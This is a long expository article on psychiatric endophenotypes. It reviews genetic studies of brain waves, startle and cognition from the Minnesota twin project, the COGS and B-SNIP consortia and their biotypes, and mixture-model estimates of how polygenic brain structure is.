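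The 204 candidate genes, which the group had selected from a database, produced nothing. They covered the major neurotransmitter systems, the breakdown of alcohol and nicotine, and the brain's own opioids and cannabinoids. According to Iacono, the project could not confirm any finding from the earlier literature. In *Psychiatry* (2014), the science blogger Neuroskeptic counted the empty cells in the group's summary table and found that more than 89% of the searches had turned up nothing.

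### Rare variants and whole genomes

A common-variant GWAS cannot detect rare mutations with large effects, like those that cause long QT syndrome. In *Genetic associations of nonsynonymous exonic variants with psychophysiological endophenotypes*, Vrieze, Malone and colleagues (2014) looked for such mutations among about 85,000 rare variants that alter a protein.

Rare variants are hard to study because so few people carry them. To find ten carriers of a variant that occurs in one person in 10,000, researchers have to test 100,000 people. The group therefore also combined the variants within each gene, using two tests. In the first, they counted each person's rare variants in the gene and checked whether the count predicted the person's score. This test works best if all the variants shift the trait in the same direction. In the second, they checked whether the variants' effects, in either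 direction, differed from zero by more than would be expected by chance.

One variant, in the gene PARD3, was associated with theta waves, and one gene, PNPLA7, was associated with the change in startle during pleasant pictures. The researchers could not readily interpret the second result.

The array used in that study covers only known variants in coding regions, which make up less than 2% of the genome. *In search of rare variants* (Vrieze, Malone and colleagues, 2014), the final study, reported whole-genome sequencing of 1,325 people from 602 families, which found 27 million variants. Sequencing everyone was too expensive, so the researchers copied the genotypes of 381 people to their unsequenced identical twins. They then had both a genome and laboratory data for between 802 and 1,185 people, depending on the measure. No variant was significant at the stricter threshold of 4 × 10⁻⁹ that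 so many tests required.

The researchers next used the sequenced genomes to fill in the missing variants of the other participants, a procedure called imputation. It works because people who share a stretch of measured variants usually also share the unmeasured variants within it. In this larger sample, two variants in the gene ALK were significantly associated with the frequency of alpha waves. The researchers checked these variants by directly genotyping 48 DNA samples from 12 families and found an imputation error. Once they corrected the error, neither association was significant.

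Four genes passed the threshold in the full sample. GBX2, associated with beta waves, seemed the most plausible because it helps control brain development. But that result depended on two poorly imputed variants that each appeared only once. Another of the four, SLC27A6, is not active in the brain.

Four results is also about the number that chance would produce. The sequencing study ran three kinds of test (one for single variants and two for genes) on 17 measures in two samples, for a total of 102 searches. Each search had a threshold that allowed a 5% chance of a false positive, so the study would produce about five false positives on average even if no variant had any effect.

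The failure to find rare variants is less conclusive than the failure to find common ones. For a variant carried by one person in 100 to explain 1% of the variance, carriers' scores must differ from other people's by a full standard deviation. A mutation found in only one family would be almost impossible to detect at any realistic effect size, so the study cannot rule out that a few families have their own mutations with large effects.

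### Sample size

*Psychophysiology* published several commentaries alongside the results. Miller, Clayson and Yee (2014), in *Hunting genes, hunting endophenotypes*, considered the shortage of positive findings informative in itself. Munafò and Flint (2014), in *The genetic architecture of psychophysiological phenotypes*, thought the sample was probably too small to detect common variants reliably.

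They were right about the study's power. With 4,000 people, a GWAS has about an 80% chance of detecting a variant that explains 1% of the variance, but about a 0.03% chance of detecting one that explains 0.1%. The Minnesota sample had somewhat less power than this, because relatives share much of their DNA and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated people.

Still, there had been reason to expect success. Vrieze and colleagues point out that geneticists found variants for the QT interval, cholesterol and bone density with fewer than 5,000 people, while height and body mass index needed closer to 20,000. If brain waves and startle responses had been as close to the genes as their advocates supposed, the sample needed to find their variants should have been nearer in size to that for cholesterol than to that for height.

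In *Knowns and unknowns for psychophysiological endophenotypes*, Iacono, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2014) replied to the commentaries by calling for consortia large enough to find the many variants involved. But larger samples could not support the original argument for endophenotypes, which was that such samples would be unnecessary. Iacono returned to this point in 2018, writing that with tens of thousands of participants, researchers should be able to work out the genetics of these traits, but at a considerably higher cost than for traits measured with questionnaires and interviews.

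The abstract of the 2014 reply describes endophenotypes as no simpler genetically than clinical phenotypes. The evidence supports only the more careful version in a passage Neuroskeptic quotes, that they are not simple enough to help find genes in a sample of Minnesota's size. The study makes it very unlikely that any common variant explains much more than 1% of the variance in an endophenotype. But the known schizophrenia variants have effects far below 1%, so a variant could influence the P300 several times more strongly than it influences schizophrenia and this study would still have missed it.

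### The choice of measures

The group may have picked the wrong traits. It had chosen them about two decades earlier, around the time the Human Genome Project began, and Vrieze and colleagues concede that one could regard the traits as still relatively complex and distant from the genes. They also think it likely that some other endophenotype has variants detectable in a sample of this size.

The group defends its results as still relevant to current research, because many of the measures reflected basic brain function as much when the group chose them as they did in 2014. It extends the lesson to the Research Domain Criteria, a programme from the US National Institute of Mental Health that studies neural systems instead of diagnoses, since anyone who expects those systems to have simple genetics faces the same problem.

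Neuroskeptic questions whether any of these traits is really basic. Alpha wave frequency is easy to measure and looks like hard science, but it depends on the activity of the whole brain, as personality does. On this view, its complicated genetics is unsurprising.

In 2018 Iacono wrote that resting heart rate was the only psychiatric endophenotype with widely accepted genetic variants. Medical researchers had found those variants for their own purposes, and hardly anyone had considered heart rate an endophenotype. He compared brain waves with heart rate, cholesterol, bone density and body mass index, and placed them all in the same category of polygenic traits.

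### Polygenic scores and composite measures

Researchers can also combine several measures into one. If the P300 and a related brain rhythm reflect the same process, each with its own noise, their combination should reflect that process more accurately than either alone. The 2014 study included two composites, the genetic factor for the P300 and the general factor for skin conductance, and neither stood out.

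The group made a more thorough attempt eight years later. Harper, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Using multivariate endophenotypes to identify psychophysiological mechanisms associated with polygenic scores*, took 11 measures from 4,893 of the Minnesota participants, including some new ones based on brain rhythms during the P300 task. They used principal component analysis to combine these into four composites, each of measures that tend to rise and fall together. One combined the P300 with delta waves after a target. Another combined antisaccade errors with theta waves at the front of the head, which the researchers interpreted as a measure of self-control.

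They tested whether the composites were associated with polygenic scores for schizophrenia, alcohol use, smoking, cannabis use and years of education, rather than with single variants. An earlier analysis of the same sample had tested a schizophrenia score against single measures and found no association that survived correction for multiple tests.

This time, people with higher schizophrenia scores had slightly weaker P300 and delta responses (standardised effect −0.032, 95% confidence interval −0.059 to −0.003). The self-control composite was lower in people with higher scores for drinking and smoking, and higher in those with higher scores for education. Each association explained 0.10–0.12% of the variance.

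Four of the 20 tests were significant, whereas chance alone would produce one on average. Their confidence intervals all come close to zero, corresponding to p values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so none would remain significant after a standard correction for 20 tests. The overall pattern may well be real, but any one of the four associations could be a false positive.

It is also unclear whether combining the measures explains why the second attempt succeeded. Harper and colleagues had also switched to a polygenic score from a larger schizophrenia GWAS, used better software to calculate it and added new measures. They list all of these as possible reasons.

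Antisaccade errors are a proposed endophenotype for schizophrenia, and in the Rhineland Study people with higher schizophrenia scores made more of them. In Minnesota, however, the composite that included antisaccade errors had no significant association with the schizophrenia score. With effects this small, results can easily differ between two studies by chance.

Harper and colleagues hoped that the EEG group of ENIGMA, an international consortium for the genetics of brain measures, would test their findings in a larger sample. The Minnesota researchers had joined it by 2014.

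### Uses other than finding genes

The critics of endophenotypes did not want to abandon them. Flint, Timpson and Munafò concluded in *Assessing the utility of intermediate phenotypes for genetic mapping of psychiatric disease* (2014) that such traits are likely to be most valuable for understanding mechanism, which is similar to the argument made earlier in defence of brain imaging.

Munafò and Flint give smoking as an example. Variants in a cluster of nicotinic receptor genes on chromosome 15 influence how heavily people smoke. One of them explains about 1% of the variance in cigarettes per day but 4% of the variance in levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. People who smoke the same number of cigarettes can take in very different amounts of nicotine, depending on how deeply they inhale, and cotinine reflects the amount they absorb.

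The sample-size formula implies that a GWAS would need about 4,000 people to find this variant by counting cigarettes and about 1,000 by measuring cotinine. Gottesman and Gould had hoped for this kind of gain. But cotinine and cigarette counts both measure exposure to nicotine, and cotinine measures it more accurately. The P300 is not a more accurate measure of schizophrenia, and a person can have a small P300 without having the illness.

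Iacono sees other uses for the measures. Because they reflect inherited risk, researchers can follow young people who score poorly and study which experiences lead to illness. Some studies have used endophenotypes to predict mental disorders up to 12 years ahead.

The early hope that each disorder would have its own endophenotype has not been fulfilled. Of 36 electrophysiological measures that Iacono and two colleagues reviewed, half were associated with three to seven disorders, and most disorders had several endophenotypes. Dukart, Lotter and colleagues (2026) named this kind of overlap in the title of their paper, *The many-to-many problem of endophenotypes in psychiatry*. The overlap makes the measures poor diagnostic tests, but Iacono argues that it could help explain why disorders so often occur together.

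He cites a study of families with Tourette syndrome, many of whose members also had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The researchers examined an obsession with symmetry and order, which they could assess without a laboratory. People with this trait had higher polygenic scores for Tourette syndrome but not for obsessive-compulsive disorder, although psychiatrists ordinarily count the obsession as a symptom of the latter.

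## COGS and B-SNIP, two large endophenotype consortia

The Minnesota group studied a cross-section of the population, few of whom had a psychotic disorder. Two American consortia instead recruited patients and gave them many of the same kinds of tests. The Consortium on the Genetics of Schizophrenia (COGS) looked for genes that influence the test results. The Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network on Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP), founded in 2007, looked for biological differences between psychotic disorders. When its researchers found no clear differences, they used the test results to sort patients into new groups, which they called biotypes.

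### The COGS families

COGS recruited families at seven sites. Each family had to include a person with schizophrenia, a sibling without it and both parents. *Genetic assessment of additional endophenotypes* (Greenwood, Lazzeroni and colleagues, 2016) reports a final sample of 296 families, in which 1,004 people took the laboratory tests. Including both ill and well siblings widens the range of scores within a family, which makes genetic influences on them easier to detect. But the sample contained only 16 pairs of siblings who both had schizophrenia, too few to test whether a genomic region linked to an endophenotype was also linked to the disorder.

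COGS chose 12 main endophenotypes. Three were P50 suppression, antisaccade performance and prepulse inhibition (the reduction in startle when a weak sound comes just before a loud one). The other nine were abilities such as attention, memory and reasoning, measured with tasks like reordering a jumbled string of letters and numbers or recognising emotions in faces.

Heritability estimates for these measures were modest. In the full sample they were 36% for antisaccades, 34% for spatial memory and 16% for emotion recognition. The estimate for emotion recognition had been 32% in the first 183 families, so these figures are rough. For P50 suppression, *Investigating Cortical Inhibition in First-Degree Relatives and Probands in Schizophrenia* cites an estimate of only 10% from those first families, not significantly different from zero. The twin study described earlier had estimated 68% for the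 P50 ratio. COGS used the difference between the two brain waves instead of the usual ratio because the difference was more heritable in its families.

Greenwood and colleagues later assessed 13 further measures from the same tests. Some results show that a measure can be highly heritable but only weakly related to schizophrenia.

| Measure | Heritability | Difference between patients and healthy people (*d*) |
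|---|---|---|
| Startle to a loud sound alone | 62% | 0.16 |
| Recall of a story | 51% | 1.06 |
| Repeating letters and numbers | 50% | 0.51 |
| P50 wave after the first click | 39% | 0.21 |
| Recall of a word list after a delay | 32% | 0.97 |
| Attention to three-digit numbers | 25% | 1.00 |

The startle response was the most heritable of the 13 measures but barely differed between patients and healthy people. Genes for it might be easier to find, but researchers would probably learn little about the illness from them.

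### Ninety-four candidate genes

The first large genetic study from COGS, *Analysis of 94 Candidate Genes and 12 Endophenotypes for Schizophrenia* (2011), used an array to test 1,385 variants against the 12 endophenotypes in 130 families, with data from about 370 people for each measure. The researchers had chosen the genes, including COMT and CHRNA7, for their biology or for earlier reports of association. They found associations at p < 0.01 for 46 of the 94 genes.

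That is weak evidence, because the study ran 16,620 tests. If no variant had any effect, roughly 160 variants would still reach p < 0.01 for at least one endophenotype, and the study found 147. At p < 0.001 it found 27, against about 17 expected by chance. The strongest association, between the gene NRG1 and a test of spatial processing, had a p value of 6.4 × 10⁻⁶. It narrowly missed the threshold of 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ that the researchers had calculated for the whole set of tests, though they considered that threshold too strict because the endophenotypes overlap.

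The researchers also emphasised pleiotropy, since eight genes were associated with four or more endophenotypes. ERBB4 was associated with eight, the most of any gene. But the array also contained 135 usable variants in ERBB4, more than in any other gene in the published results. If those variants were independent, chance alone would link the gene to about nine of the 12 endophenotypes. Neighbouring variants are not fully independent, which lowers that number somewhat, but eight is still close to the number expected for a gene with no effect.

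The array included more than 100 variants that previous studies had linked to schizophrenia or a related trait. Ten of these were associated with at least one endophenotype, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance. Eight of the ten effects were in the same direction as in the earlier studies, which is mildly encouraging.

The researchers' best evidence came from a new statistical test. They drew 130 families at random from their sample, allowing repeats, and did this 10,000 times to see how far each result could stray by chance. Of the real results, 47 fell outside the entire simulated range. When they applied the same comparison to simulated data with no associations, a median of two results did. They concluded that 93% of the 47 findings were probably true.

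This is hard to reconcile with their main analysis, which modelled the family relationships directly and found only 27 variants even at p < 0.001. Falling outside the range of 10,000 draws corresponds to a stricter p value, about 0.0002. Resampling whole families is supposed to allow for those relationships, but 130 families may be too few to simulate extreme results accurately. The sample was also small, with 80% power at p < 0.001 only for variants explaining at least 4% of the variance. Dozens of real effects that large would be very surprising, since the strongest common variant in the Minnesota project explained less than 1%.

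Greenwood, Light and colleagues (2012) checked the findings in a separate San Diego sample in *Association Analysis of 94 Candidate Genes and Schizophrenia-Related Endophenotypes*. They used the same array on 219 patients and healthy people of European ancestry and found associations for 38 genes. ERBB4 and NRG1 again had several associations, but they were again the genes with the most variants to test. Two studies that picked 46 and 38 of the 94 genes at random would share about 19. The researchers left P50 suppression out of the San Diego genetic analysis because it did not differ significantly between patients, who suppressed 52% of the second wave, and healthy people, who suppressed 57%.

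### Linkage and genome-wide association in COGS

Linkage analysis, which can detect a gene even if each family has a different mutation in it, suited the COGS families better. Greenwood, Swerdlow and colleagues (2013), in *Genome-wide linkage analyses of 12 endophenotypes for schizophrenia*, tested about 6,000 variants across the genome in all 296 families. One region, on the short arm of chromosome 3 (3p14), reached genome-wide significance with a LOD score of 4.0 for antisaccade performance, but a second method of analysis gave it a score of only 2.4. Emotion recognition came close to significance on chromosome 1, with a score of 3.5.

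Including these two, 12 regions scored above 2.2, the study's threshold for "suggestive" linkage. By convention, a suggestive score is one that chance produces about once per genome scan, so 12 scans, one for each endophenotype, would produce about 12 suggestive regions without any real linkage. The conventional threshold for significance is one that chance exceeds once in 20 scans, so one significant region in 12 scans is not strong evidence either.

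The antisaccade region on chromosome 3 did not reappear in the Minnesota and B-SNIP GWAS of this task, which found signals on chromosomes 2 and 7. Those studies could have missed rare mutations in the region, but nobody has identified any.

For its second phase, COGS recruited unrelated patients and healthy people. In *Genome-wide Association of Endophenotypes for Schizophrenia* (2019), Greenwood, Lazzeroni and colleagues reported a GWAS of 11 endophenotypes in 1,533 of these participants. Seven regions passed the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, including ones containing the genes NRG3 and HCN1. Eleven GWAS should produce fewer than one false region on average, so chance is a less obvious explanation for these results than for the candidate gene findings. Still, a sample of this size has 80% power only for variants that explain at least about 2.6% of the variance. The Minnesota project, with more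 than twice as many people, had found only one significant common variant. Some of the seven associations may be real, but their effects are almost certainly much smaller than estimated.

Greenwood and colleagues compared the GWAS with results from the original families and described the overlap as favourable. They used a looser threshold of p < 10⁻⁴ and considered the results as a group, so the comparison did not confirm any particular region, and they called for further validation. The consortium's papers report no independent replication of the seven GWAS regions or of the antisaccade linkage region. In a 2016 linkage scan, Greenwood and colleagues found significant or suggestive regions for six of the additional measures, but they used the original families, so these regions also need replication.

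The consortium's director, David Braff, remained optimistic. In *Familial Risk for Schizophrenia* (2018), he acknowledged that the samples were modest for comparing patients with healthy people but considered them "quite powerful" for finding genes through endophenotypes. As evidence, he cited a network of 42 genes centred on NRG1 and ERBB4. However, the genes came from the researchers' initial list, and the connections between them came from a database of known molecular interactions. Other COGS publications were more cautious. According to the 2013 linkage study, endophenotypes were perhaps biologically simpler than schizophrenia but still appeared to be highly polygenic.

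### How B-SNIP sorted patients into biotypes

B-SNIP recruited people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder (which combines psychosis with episodes of depression or mania) and bipolar disorder with psychosis. Its researchers hoped to find laboratory measures that would distinguish these diagnoses. According to a blog essay, *The Brain Architecture of Schizophrenia-Bipolar Psychosis Spectrum*, people with schizophrenia had the lowest cognitive scores, followed by those with schizoaffective disorder and then those with bipolar disorder, but the schizophrenia and bipolar groups differed by less than half a standard deviation. No measure was specific to one diagnosis.

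The researchers then set diagnosis aside, in line with the Research Domain Criteria, and asked whether they could group patients by the measures alone. They published the first biotypes in 2016, based on 711 patients. In *Differentiating Biomarker Features and Familial Characteristics of B-SNIP Psychosis Biotypes*, Parker, Trotti and colleagues (2024) describe a revised version, built in four steps with data from 1,907 patients.

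1. They tested everyone. Participants took a general cognitive battery, made eye movements towards and away from targets, and did a task in which they had to press a button quickly but hold back if a stop signal appeared. Researchers recorded their EEG during pairs of clicks, during a series of tones with occasional targets, and during the silent gaps between pairs of clicks.
2. They condensed the results. Principal component analysis within each task left 11 composite scores, which the researchers call bio-factors.
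3. They chose the number of groups. Of 24 statistical methods for estimating it, ten favoured three groups, more than favoured any other number.
4. They sorted the patients with an algorithm called k-means. It starts with three provisional centres and assigns each patient to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its patients and reassigns everyone, repeating this until the groups stop changing. Here that took 43 rounds.

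The algorithm had no information about diagnosis, and all three diagnoses appear in every biotype.

| | Biotype 1 | Biotype 2 | Biotype 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 630 | 631 | 646 |
| Cognition | Poor | Poor | Near normal |
| Brain response to sounds | Weak | Closer to normal | Near normal |
| Background brain activity | Low | High | Near normal |
| Most distinctive feature | Weak responses overall | Poor inhibition, such as antisaccade errors | Slightly unusual responses to notable sounds |
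| Everyday functioning (healthy average 85) | 52 | 51 | 56 |

Biotypes 1 and 2 have similarly poor cognitive scores, but their EEG recordings deviate from normal in opposite directions. B-SNIP researchers suggest that the brain responds too weakly in biotype 1, while in biotype 2 excessive background activity obscures an adequate response. If so, patients who seem much alike in an interview might need different treatments.

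The biotypes also differ in racial composition. Half of the patients in biotype 1 are Black, compared with 42% in biotype 2 and 24% in biotype 3. Cognitive scores depend partly on schooling and living conditions, so the biotypes may reflect patients' circumstances as well as their biology.

### Replication and continuous data

The biotypes replicate well by ordinary standards. In a 2022 study, B-SNIP researchers ran the whole procedure separately on their original sample and on a second sample of about 700 patients. The average profiles of the three biotypes were nearly identical in the two samples (a correlation of 0.95). When the researchers sorted patients in one sample by the rules derived from the other, about 89% stayed in the same biotype. The composite scores were also fairly stable in people retested over a year, with reliabilities from 0.76 to 0.95.

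The main objection, which Parker and colleagues acknowledge, is that k-means will return three groups whether or not three groups exist. Adult height has no natural divisions, for example, but k-means would still sort adults into short, medium and tall groups. It would also find the same groups in the next large sample and assign most people consistently.

The biotypes look very much like the groups that k-means would produce from continuous data. Suppose patients differ along two unrelated dimensions, and their scores form a round cloud, densest in the middle, with no gaps or clumps. K-means set to produce three groups will cut this cloud like a pie into three equal slices, with centres about 2.6 within-slice standard deviations apart. In the 2022 study, the centres of the biotypes were between 2.07 and 2.64 standard deviations apart on a two-dimensional plot. In the larger study, the three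 groups were almost exactly equal in size.

The wide separation of the biotypes is therefore not evidence against a continuum, though this does not prove that they are slices of one. Getting the same groups again in the replication implies that the scores have a consistent overall shape, because k-means could divide a perfectly round cloud of scores at any angle. But a lopsided cloud would be enough to produce the same groups twice, even if it contained no separate clusters.

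Parker and colleagues offer two statistical replies. One is that they used 24 methods to estimate the number of groups. Most such methods can only compare solutions with two or more groups, so they cannot show that there is just one. The gap statistic can, because it compares the real data with data that have no clusters, and it also gave three groups. This is the best direct evidence for distinct groups, but it is one result among 24, and 14 of the methods did not give three.

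They also reply that group membership is consistent. When they repeated the clustering on random subsets of more than 1,000 patients, agreement with the full solution was above 80% after correction for chance. But continuous data could produce the same consistency, as the example of height shows. A stronger test would be to simulate patients from a single continuous distribution with the same correlations between measures, then check whether the real patients form tighter groups than the simulated ones.

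The number of groups also depends on what researchers measure. According to the review *Biomarker discovery using machine learning in the psychosis spectrum*, studies that cluster patients by brain structure have usually found two subtypes, one with widespread loss of grey matter and one with relatively normal anatomy, though some have found a different number.

### Measures left out of the clustering

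The algorithm chose groups that differ on the 11 composite scores, so differences on those scores cannot validate the biotypes. B-SNIP researchers therefore also compared the biotypes on other measures. They write in *Volume and Tempo* (2026) that several of these comparisons favour biotypes over diagnoses.

The evidence from brain structure is mixed. *Supervised machine learning classification of psychosis biotypes based on brain structure* describes classifiers trained to tell patients from healthy people using maps of grey matter. Their accuracy was 70% for biotype 1, 65% for biotype 2 and 56% for biotype 3, compared with 64% for schizophrenia, 64% for schizoaffective disorder and 59% for bipolar disorder. Only the biotype 1 classifier was specific, meaning it did not also flag patients from the other biotypes. Its output was related to estimated intellectual ability before any illness,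 in healthy people as well as patients, so it may partly have detected general ability.

Other scanning studies rank the biotypes by severity. The review *Markers of Schizophrenia* reports grey matter loss that is extensive in biotype 1, intermediate in biotype 2 and slight in biotype 3. *Brain gray matter network organization in psychotic disorders* likewise found the most severe alterations in biotype 1 and the mildest in biotype 3. One would expect this order if the biotypes lay on a single continuum of severity.

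EEG measures fit that continuum less well. The researchers played 437 participants a sound that pulsed 40 times a second. The brain's response at that rate was low in biotype 1 and high in biotype 2, although both groups have poor cognition, so at least two dimensions seem necessary to describe the differences between patients. But this measure has a lot in common with the EEG scores used in the clustering, since someone whose brain produces weak signals in one recording will probably do so in another. The result also does not require separate types, because patients could vary continuously along both dimensions.

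Everyday functioning differs little between the biotypes. Patients in biotype 3 had near-normal laboratory results but scored only four or five points higher than the other patients on a scale where the average healthy person scored about 30 points above all three groups.

The researchers also tested 705 relatives without psychosis. Compared with healthy people, relatives of patients in biotype 1 had weaker brain responses to tones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and less background activity (by 0.63). In relatives of the other patients, these differences were at most 0.16. Relatives of patients in biotype 2 had the worst antisaccade scores. This suggests that some of the features run in families.

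The high background activity that distinguishes biotype 2 did not appear in relatives, whose activity during silence was slightly below that of healthy people. Only five of the 11 composite scores differed between the groups of relatives. Parker and colleagues suggest that some of the others may result from the illness rather than reflect inherited risk.

The data from relatives also cannot establish whether the biotypes are distinct. They show that the measures run in families, which would be true with or without natural groups. If we divided people into three groups by height, for example, the relatives of the tall group would also be taller than average.

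### Genetic differences between biotypes

If the biotypes had different causes, we might expect them to differ genetically. In *Genetic Analysis of Psychosis Biotypes*, Xia, Alliey-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared polygenic scores for schizophrenia in about 1,500 patients and 685 healthy people. All three biotypes had higher scores than healthy people and did not differ significantly from one another, although the researchers had expected biotype 3 to be closer to healthy people, as it is on the laboratory measures. Scores for bipolar disorder, which the researchers could test only in people of European ancestry, gave the same result.

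The study had about 500 patients in each biotype, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, or a little over half the average gap between patients and healthy people, so smaller differences may exist. Current polygenic scores also measure overall risk, so two biotypes could have the same score but different underlying variants.

Xia and colleagues looked for such differences by predicting from each person's DNA how active thousands of genes would be in the brain. They found 12 genes or gene products whose predicted activity was associated with particular biotypes. The same method found no differences between patients as a whole and healthy people, or between diagnoses. They took the 12 associations as a reason to study the biotypes separately. But they had made many comparisons, and they could not attempt an independent replication because no other dataset contains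 both biotypes and DNA. They repeated the analysis on random subsets containing 80% of the sample, but this cannot reveal an error common to the whole sample.

### The clozapine trial

Parker and colleagues write that the ability to tailor treatment and improve outcomes "will be the ultimate validator" of the biotypes. This standard is sensible because doctors can use a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure, if it predicts who will benefit from a drug.

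The first large test involves clozapine, the most effective antipsychotic, which doctors prescribe sparingly because of its side effects. Clozapine increases slow EEG rhythms that are weak in biotype 1. Among patients already taking it, those in biotype 1 had close to normal background activity, while those in biotypes 2 and 3 were further from normal than patients on other treatments. But doctors had not assigned the drug at random, so other differences between the patients could explain these results.

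A randomised trial at five sites is comparing clozapine with risperidone, another antipsychotic. The hypothesis in MedPath's *CLOZAPINE Response in Biotype-1* is that patients in biotype 1 respond especially well to clozapine because of their low background activity. Patients in biotype 2 serve as the comparison group. According to MedPath, the researchers plan to screen 524 people and enrol 320, and neither patients nor doctors will know who receives which drug. The main outcome is the change in a standard symptom score over 14 weeks.

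Clozapine's advantage over risperidone has to be larger in biotype 1 than in biotype 2, because an advantage seen in biotype 1 might occur in everyone. With 80 patients in each of the four combinations of drug and biotype, the trial has 80% power only if this difference is at least about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller but still useful one. The trial has no results yet, and a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, last updated in May 2026, gives April 2027 as the expected completion date.

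## Brain structure, where the genetics is somewhat simpler

Measures of brain structure provide the best evidence that an endophenotype can have simpler genetics than a disorder. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) measures the volume of structures deep in the brain, and the surface area and thickness of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Repeat scans of the same person agree well for all but a few small regions, and tens of thousands of people have now been scanned and provided DNA. Geneticists can now test the early hope that such measures would involve fewer genes than a diagnosis by estimating how many variants influence each trait and how strongly.

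### Polygenicity and discoverability

Polygenicity is the estimated proportion of variants that affect a trait, and discoverability is the typical size of their effects. Two traits can be equally heritable but differ in both.

Researchers can learn little about either quantity from a list of significant GWAS results, because most variants with real effects fall short of the threshold. A mixture model instead uses the results for every variant. For each one, a GWAS produces a z score, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The scores of variants with no effect follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while those of variants with an effect spread more widely, and the spread grows with the size of the effects and of the sample. The model treats the observed scores as a mixture of the two curves, and researchers fit it by finding the proportions and spreads that make those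 scores most probable.

Suppose that common variants explain 30% of the variance in each of two traits, with 1,000 variants of equal effect in the first and 10,000 in the second. In a GWAS of 30,000 people, the scores for the first trait's variants would centre on 3 or −3, and about seven of the variants would pass the threshold of 5.45. The scores for the second trait's variants would centre on about 0.95 or −0.95, and probably none would pass. The model can tell the two traits apart because the first produces a small number of extreme scores, while the second slightly widens the distribution of scores across many more variants.

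People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant with no effect of its own can have a high score because of its neighbour. The software corrects for this with reference data on which variants tend to occur together. It estimates how many variants have an effect without identifying them.

### Ninety-one traits compared

In *Evaluating brain structure traits as endophenotypes using polygenicity and discoverability* (2020), Matoba, Love and Stein applied a mixture model called GENESIS to published GWAS of 91 traits. Most were measures of brain structure: the surface area and thickness of the whole cortex and of 34 regions within it, and the volumes of seven structures beneath the cortex. The others included five psychiatric disorders, two neurodegenerative diseases, smoking, drinking, intelligence, height and body mass index.

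The two whole-cortex measures were less polygenic than the psychiatric disorders taken together (p = 0.006, adjusted for multiple comparisons), and their variants had larger effects (adjusted p = 4 × 10⁻⁹). They also compared favourably with intelligence, smoking and drinking. Matoba and colleagues projected how many people a GWAS would need to find variants accounting for 99% of the heritability due to common variants. It would need about 8 million for total surface area, 8.65 million for average thickness and more than 20 million for depression.

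That is an advantage, as Gottesman and Gould predicted, but a far smaller one than they had hoped. The model estimated that 9,949 variants influence total surface area (95% confidence interval 6,552 to 13,346), or about 0.9% of the roughly one million variants included. Estimates for individual regions ranged from about 2,400 variants to about 10,800. Eight million scans would be about 150 times as many as in the largest cortical GWAS published by then.

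The advantage also depends on the disorder. The table compares each one with total surface area, using adjusted p values.

| Disorder | Difference in polygenicity | Difference in typical effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.01 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Schizophrenia | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| ADHD | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Autism | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Surface area was clearly less polygenic than depression and schizophrenia, but depression was the only disorder whose variants had significantly smaller effects. When Matoba and colleagues removed depression from the disorders, the overall difference in effect size was no longer significant (p = 0.33). The estimates for the other disorders are imprecise, so this does not show that their variants have effects as large as those for surface area. But depression's effects may look unusually small because the data included people who met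 only a broad definition of the illness. A loosely defined trait, like a badly measured one, will appear to have weaker genetic effects.

Another concern is that small samples tend to exaggerate effects, and the surface area GWAS had about 33,000 people on average, compared with 194,000 for the behavioural traits. Matoba and colleagues checked for this with successive schizophrenia GWAS, whose effective sample sizes grew from 31,000 to 99,000. The estimated effects shrank as the samples grew, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Some of brain structure's apparent advantage may also disappear as its samples grow.

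### Later estimates

Two later studies used a different mixture model, MiXeR, and found a larger gap. Cheng, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *Shared genetic architecture between schizophrenia and subcortical brain volumes*, estimated that 9,574 variants influence schizophrenia but only 994 to 2,861 influence each of eight brain volumes. A typical variant for a brain volume explained two to six times as much variance as a typical variant for schizophrenia. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Shared genetic architecture of cortical morphology and psychiatric disorders*, estimated 1,651 variants for total surface area, 1,742 for average thickness and between 6,079 and 11,190 for each of six psychiatric disorders. Discoverability was about five times as high for surface area as for schizophrenia, so by the formula given earlier, finding a typical variant for surface area would take about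 a fifth as many people.

These results strengthen Matoba and colleagues' case, particularly for schizophrenia. But the absolute numbers are unreliable, since one model estimates that about 10,000 variants affect surface area and the other fewer than 2,000. The estimates differ partly because MiXeR's usual figure counts only the strongest variants, which together explain 90% of the heritability due to common variants. If effects follow a bell curve, fewer than half of the variants are enough to reach 90%. Adjusting for this still leaves a gap of at least twofold, which may come from the models' other assumptions or from the data.

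MiXeR has been tested on height. According to van der Meer, Hindley and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Genetic Landscape of Psychiatric Disorders With the MiXeR Toolset*, the model predicted about 9,400 variants, and a GWAS of 5.4 million people later accounted for all of the common-variant heritability with 9,683. Those numbers are close, but Cheng and colleagues got an estimate of only 4,026 with the same software and data from about 694,000 people. Since estimates for height can differ this much even with such a large sample, those for brain measures, which come from about 35,000 people, could also be well off.

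Conventional GWAS results also suggest that brain structure is easier to study than the Minnesota laboratory measures. Grasby, Jahanshad and colleagues (2020), in *The genetic architecture of the human cerebral cortex*, analysed 51,665 people from 60 cohorts for the ENIGMA consortium. After correcting for testing 70 measures, they found 199 associations, 187 with surface area and 12 with thickness. The strongest variant explained 1.03% of the variance in the surface area of the precentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that controls movement. A GWAS of about 4,000 people could have found it. But polygenic scores built from all the results explained only 2–3% of the variance in total surface area or average thickness, and Grasby and colleagues describe the genetics of the cortex as highly polygenic.

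Researchers have since measured the brain in more detail and in more countries. *Genetic insights into human cortical organization and development* (2023) reports 4,349 genetic associations with 2,347 cortical measures in 36,843 people, about two per measure. *Genomic analysis of intracranial and subcortical brain volumes yields polygenic scores* (2024) combined 49 samples from 19 countries.

### Why an easier trait can still be uninformative

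The sample size a GWAS needs depends only on the genetics of the trait it measures. Its results are informative about schizophrenia only if the same variants also affect schizophrenia, and in a consistent direction.

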